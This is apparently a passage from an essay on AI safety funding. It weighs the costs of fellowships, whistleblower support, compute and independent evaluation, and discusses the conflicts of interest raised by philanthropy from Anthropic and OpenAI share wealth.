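The pay gap is far wider at the top. The Brookings commentary put the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. Shares matter even more at Anthropic, where about half of the 5,300 employees take part in a scheme to donate some of theirs. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion, or nearly $9 million each. That average is misleading because early employees hold far more than recent ones, but many staff are still giving away more than any nonprofit could pay them in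 a career.

Donors can't close such a gap, but they can make leaving affordable. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries, and thinks many people at frontier companies could do more good by starting their own projects. It has launched Project Tailwind, a programme to find and fund founders. The timing may be good, because most Anthropic employees can't sell the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, and after that some will be rich enough that a nonprofit's salary won't matter to them.

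### What $10 million buys

A donor who thinks insiders matter most would pay to support whistleblowers, train people for company safety teams and develop techniques that companies can adopt. One who thinks outsiders matter most would pay for senior salaries, computing power and independent evaluation. All but two of the costs below are illustrative. The cost of a research project is the average grant in a round that gave 11 recipients more than $5 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The cost of evaluation is half of Coefficient's recent two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

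| What the donor pays for | Cost | What $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships that lead to company safety jobs | $60,000 per fellow | 167 fellows |
| Techniques for companies to adopt | $450,000 per project | 22 projects |
| Legal help for whistleblowers | $250,000 per case | 40 cases |
| Senior researchers at nonprofits | $500,000 per year of work | 20 years of work |
| Computing power for outsiders | $3 per chip per hour | 380 chips for a year |
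| An outside group of Redwood's size | $35 million a year | three and a half months |

Training looks cheap because the companies pay the salaries afterwards. Suppose one fellow in ten joins a company's safety team and stays for four years. The donor's 167 fellows then supply about 67 years of work. If the company would have filled half of those jobs equally well anyway, the gain is 33 years, compared with 20 years from funding senior researchers outside. Funding the outside researchers is the better use of the money if a year of their work is worth more than about 1.7 times a year of a junior insider's, which is quite plausible for people who can also supervise others. If only one fellow in 30 joins a company, the gain from the fellowships falls to 11 years.

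A $10 million grant goes least far when spent on computing. By 2025, training a frontier model took more than 100,000 chips. The 380 or so that $10 million pays for are enough to study small or openly available models, but not to train a competitive one. Donors who want outsiders to study the best models have to rely on companies for access, however much they spend.

The table leaves out who else might pay. Frontier companies need trained staff and can easily afford to train them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI now funds outside researchers, and Anthropic gives its fellows money, mentoring and computing. A donor who pays for more of this may only be saving the companies money. Companies are unlikely to pay for lawyers to defend employees who expose them, and an evaluator that depends on fees from the company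 it examines isn't very independent. Careless companies also wouldn't commission techniques designed for them.

Even a donor who is convinced that insiders matter most has good reason to spend much of the money outside companies. The best things to fund are those that would help insiders but that their employers won't pay for, such as legal support and safety measures that ten people could install without much computing. Fellowships are a lower priority, unless they train people for companies that hire almost nobody to work on safety, or produce the managers and grantmakers the field lacks.

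In 2017 Open Philanthropy tried to buy influence inside a company more directly. It gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. A commenter on lukeprog's post thought the grant looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. The grant secured a seat with formal authority, which a fellowship can't, but Karnofsky left in 2021, two years before the board tried to dismiss Altman. The same approach would hardly work now, because $30 million is only about 0.04% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it sold shares in November.

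### Money from the AI companies

The largest new source of money for the field may be the industry it is supposed to check. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is a projection for all causes. Anthropic completed its sale in November, and its charitable money comes through three channels:

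- The company put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has announced no timetable for giving the money away.
- Employees have pledged shares, and the company adds up to three for each one. TechCrunch valued the staff pledges and the match at about $76 billion when the shares cost $95.
- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the price of the initial sale.

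The founders' pledge is the largest and least certain. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled the recipients, amounts or timing, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. Staff can probably give sooner, but many may use donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the charity later. The law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

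Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The gifts that Canelakes lists include $50 million for charities around San Francisco, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. Global health and animal charities are also preparing for donations. But even a small share would transform AI safety. At the 23 November price, the fund, the staff pledges and the match were worth about $144 billion, and 1% of that a year would be more than Coefficient expects to commit to the field in 2026.

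Stan objects that independent scrutiny of AI companies comes to depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood helped to investigate OpenAI, and Redwood's main funder expects the next wave of money to come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's share price fell from about $95 to $87.64 in its first three days of trading, which took $12 billion off the $156 billion that TechCrunch had estimated. An evaluator whose report had the same effect would have wiped out about twelve times what Coefficient gives the field in a year. That can influence which reports get written even if no one threatens an evaluator.

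A subtler problem is that donors tend to fund what they already believe in. Those who made their money at Anthropic probably think that careful companies can build advanced AI safely. They may pay generously for technical research and very little for campaigns to stop Anthropic. If that happened, the field's priorities would move closer to the company's, even if nobody asked for it.

The reply is that these donors are unusually well informed and want to give. Many have worked on the problem themselves and can tell a serious research proposal from a fashionable one. The founders were interested in philanthropy long before they were rich. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Jared Kaplan recalls discussing with Amodei, when both were doctoral students, which charitable causes could do the most good. Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First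 Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards that could cost the company money.

Refusing the money wouldn't make the field independent either. Moskovitz, like Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, but their giving is still tied to the company's success. AI wealth will also influence policy whether or not safety groups accept any. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI development. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group was spending millions on at least 48 races for Congress.

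The argument from expertise is strong for technical research, where good judgment is scarce and a donor's bias does limited harm. It is weak for evaluation and advocacy, because knowing a company well doesn't make anyone impartial about it. Donors can reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares before they give and by funding several years at once, so that recipients can't lose next year's budget for publishing a critical report. Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lasts three years.

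Companies can also let someone else choose who receives their money. OpenAI gave its money for the Alignment Project to the UK's AI Security Institute, which already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals, and said it would not influence which were selected. This also spares the company from having to find its own grantmakers, who are scarce. Having several funders helps too, though less than it seems to. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in 2025 from supporters who included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced. FAR.AI could survive losing one of these funders, but the money behind all three came from early investors in Anthropic.
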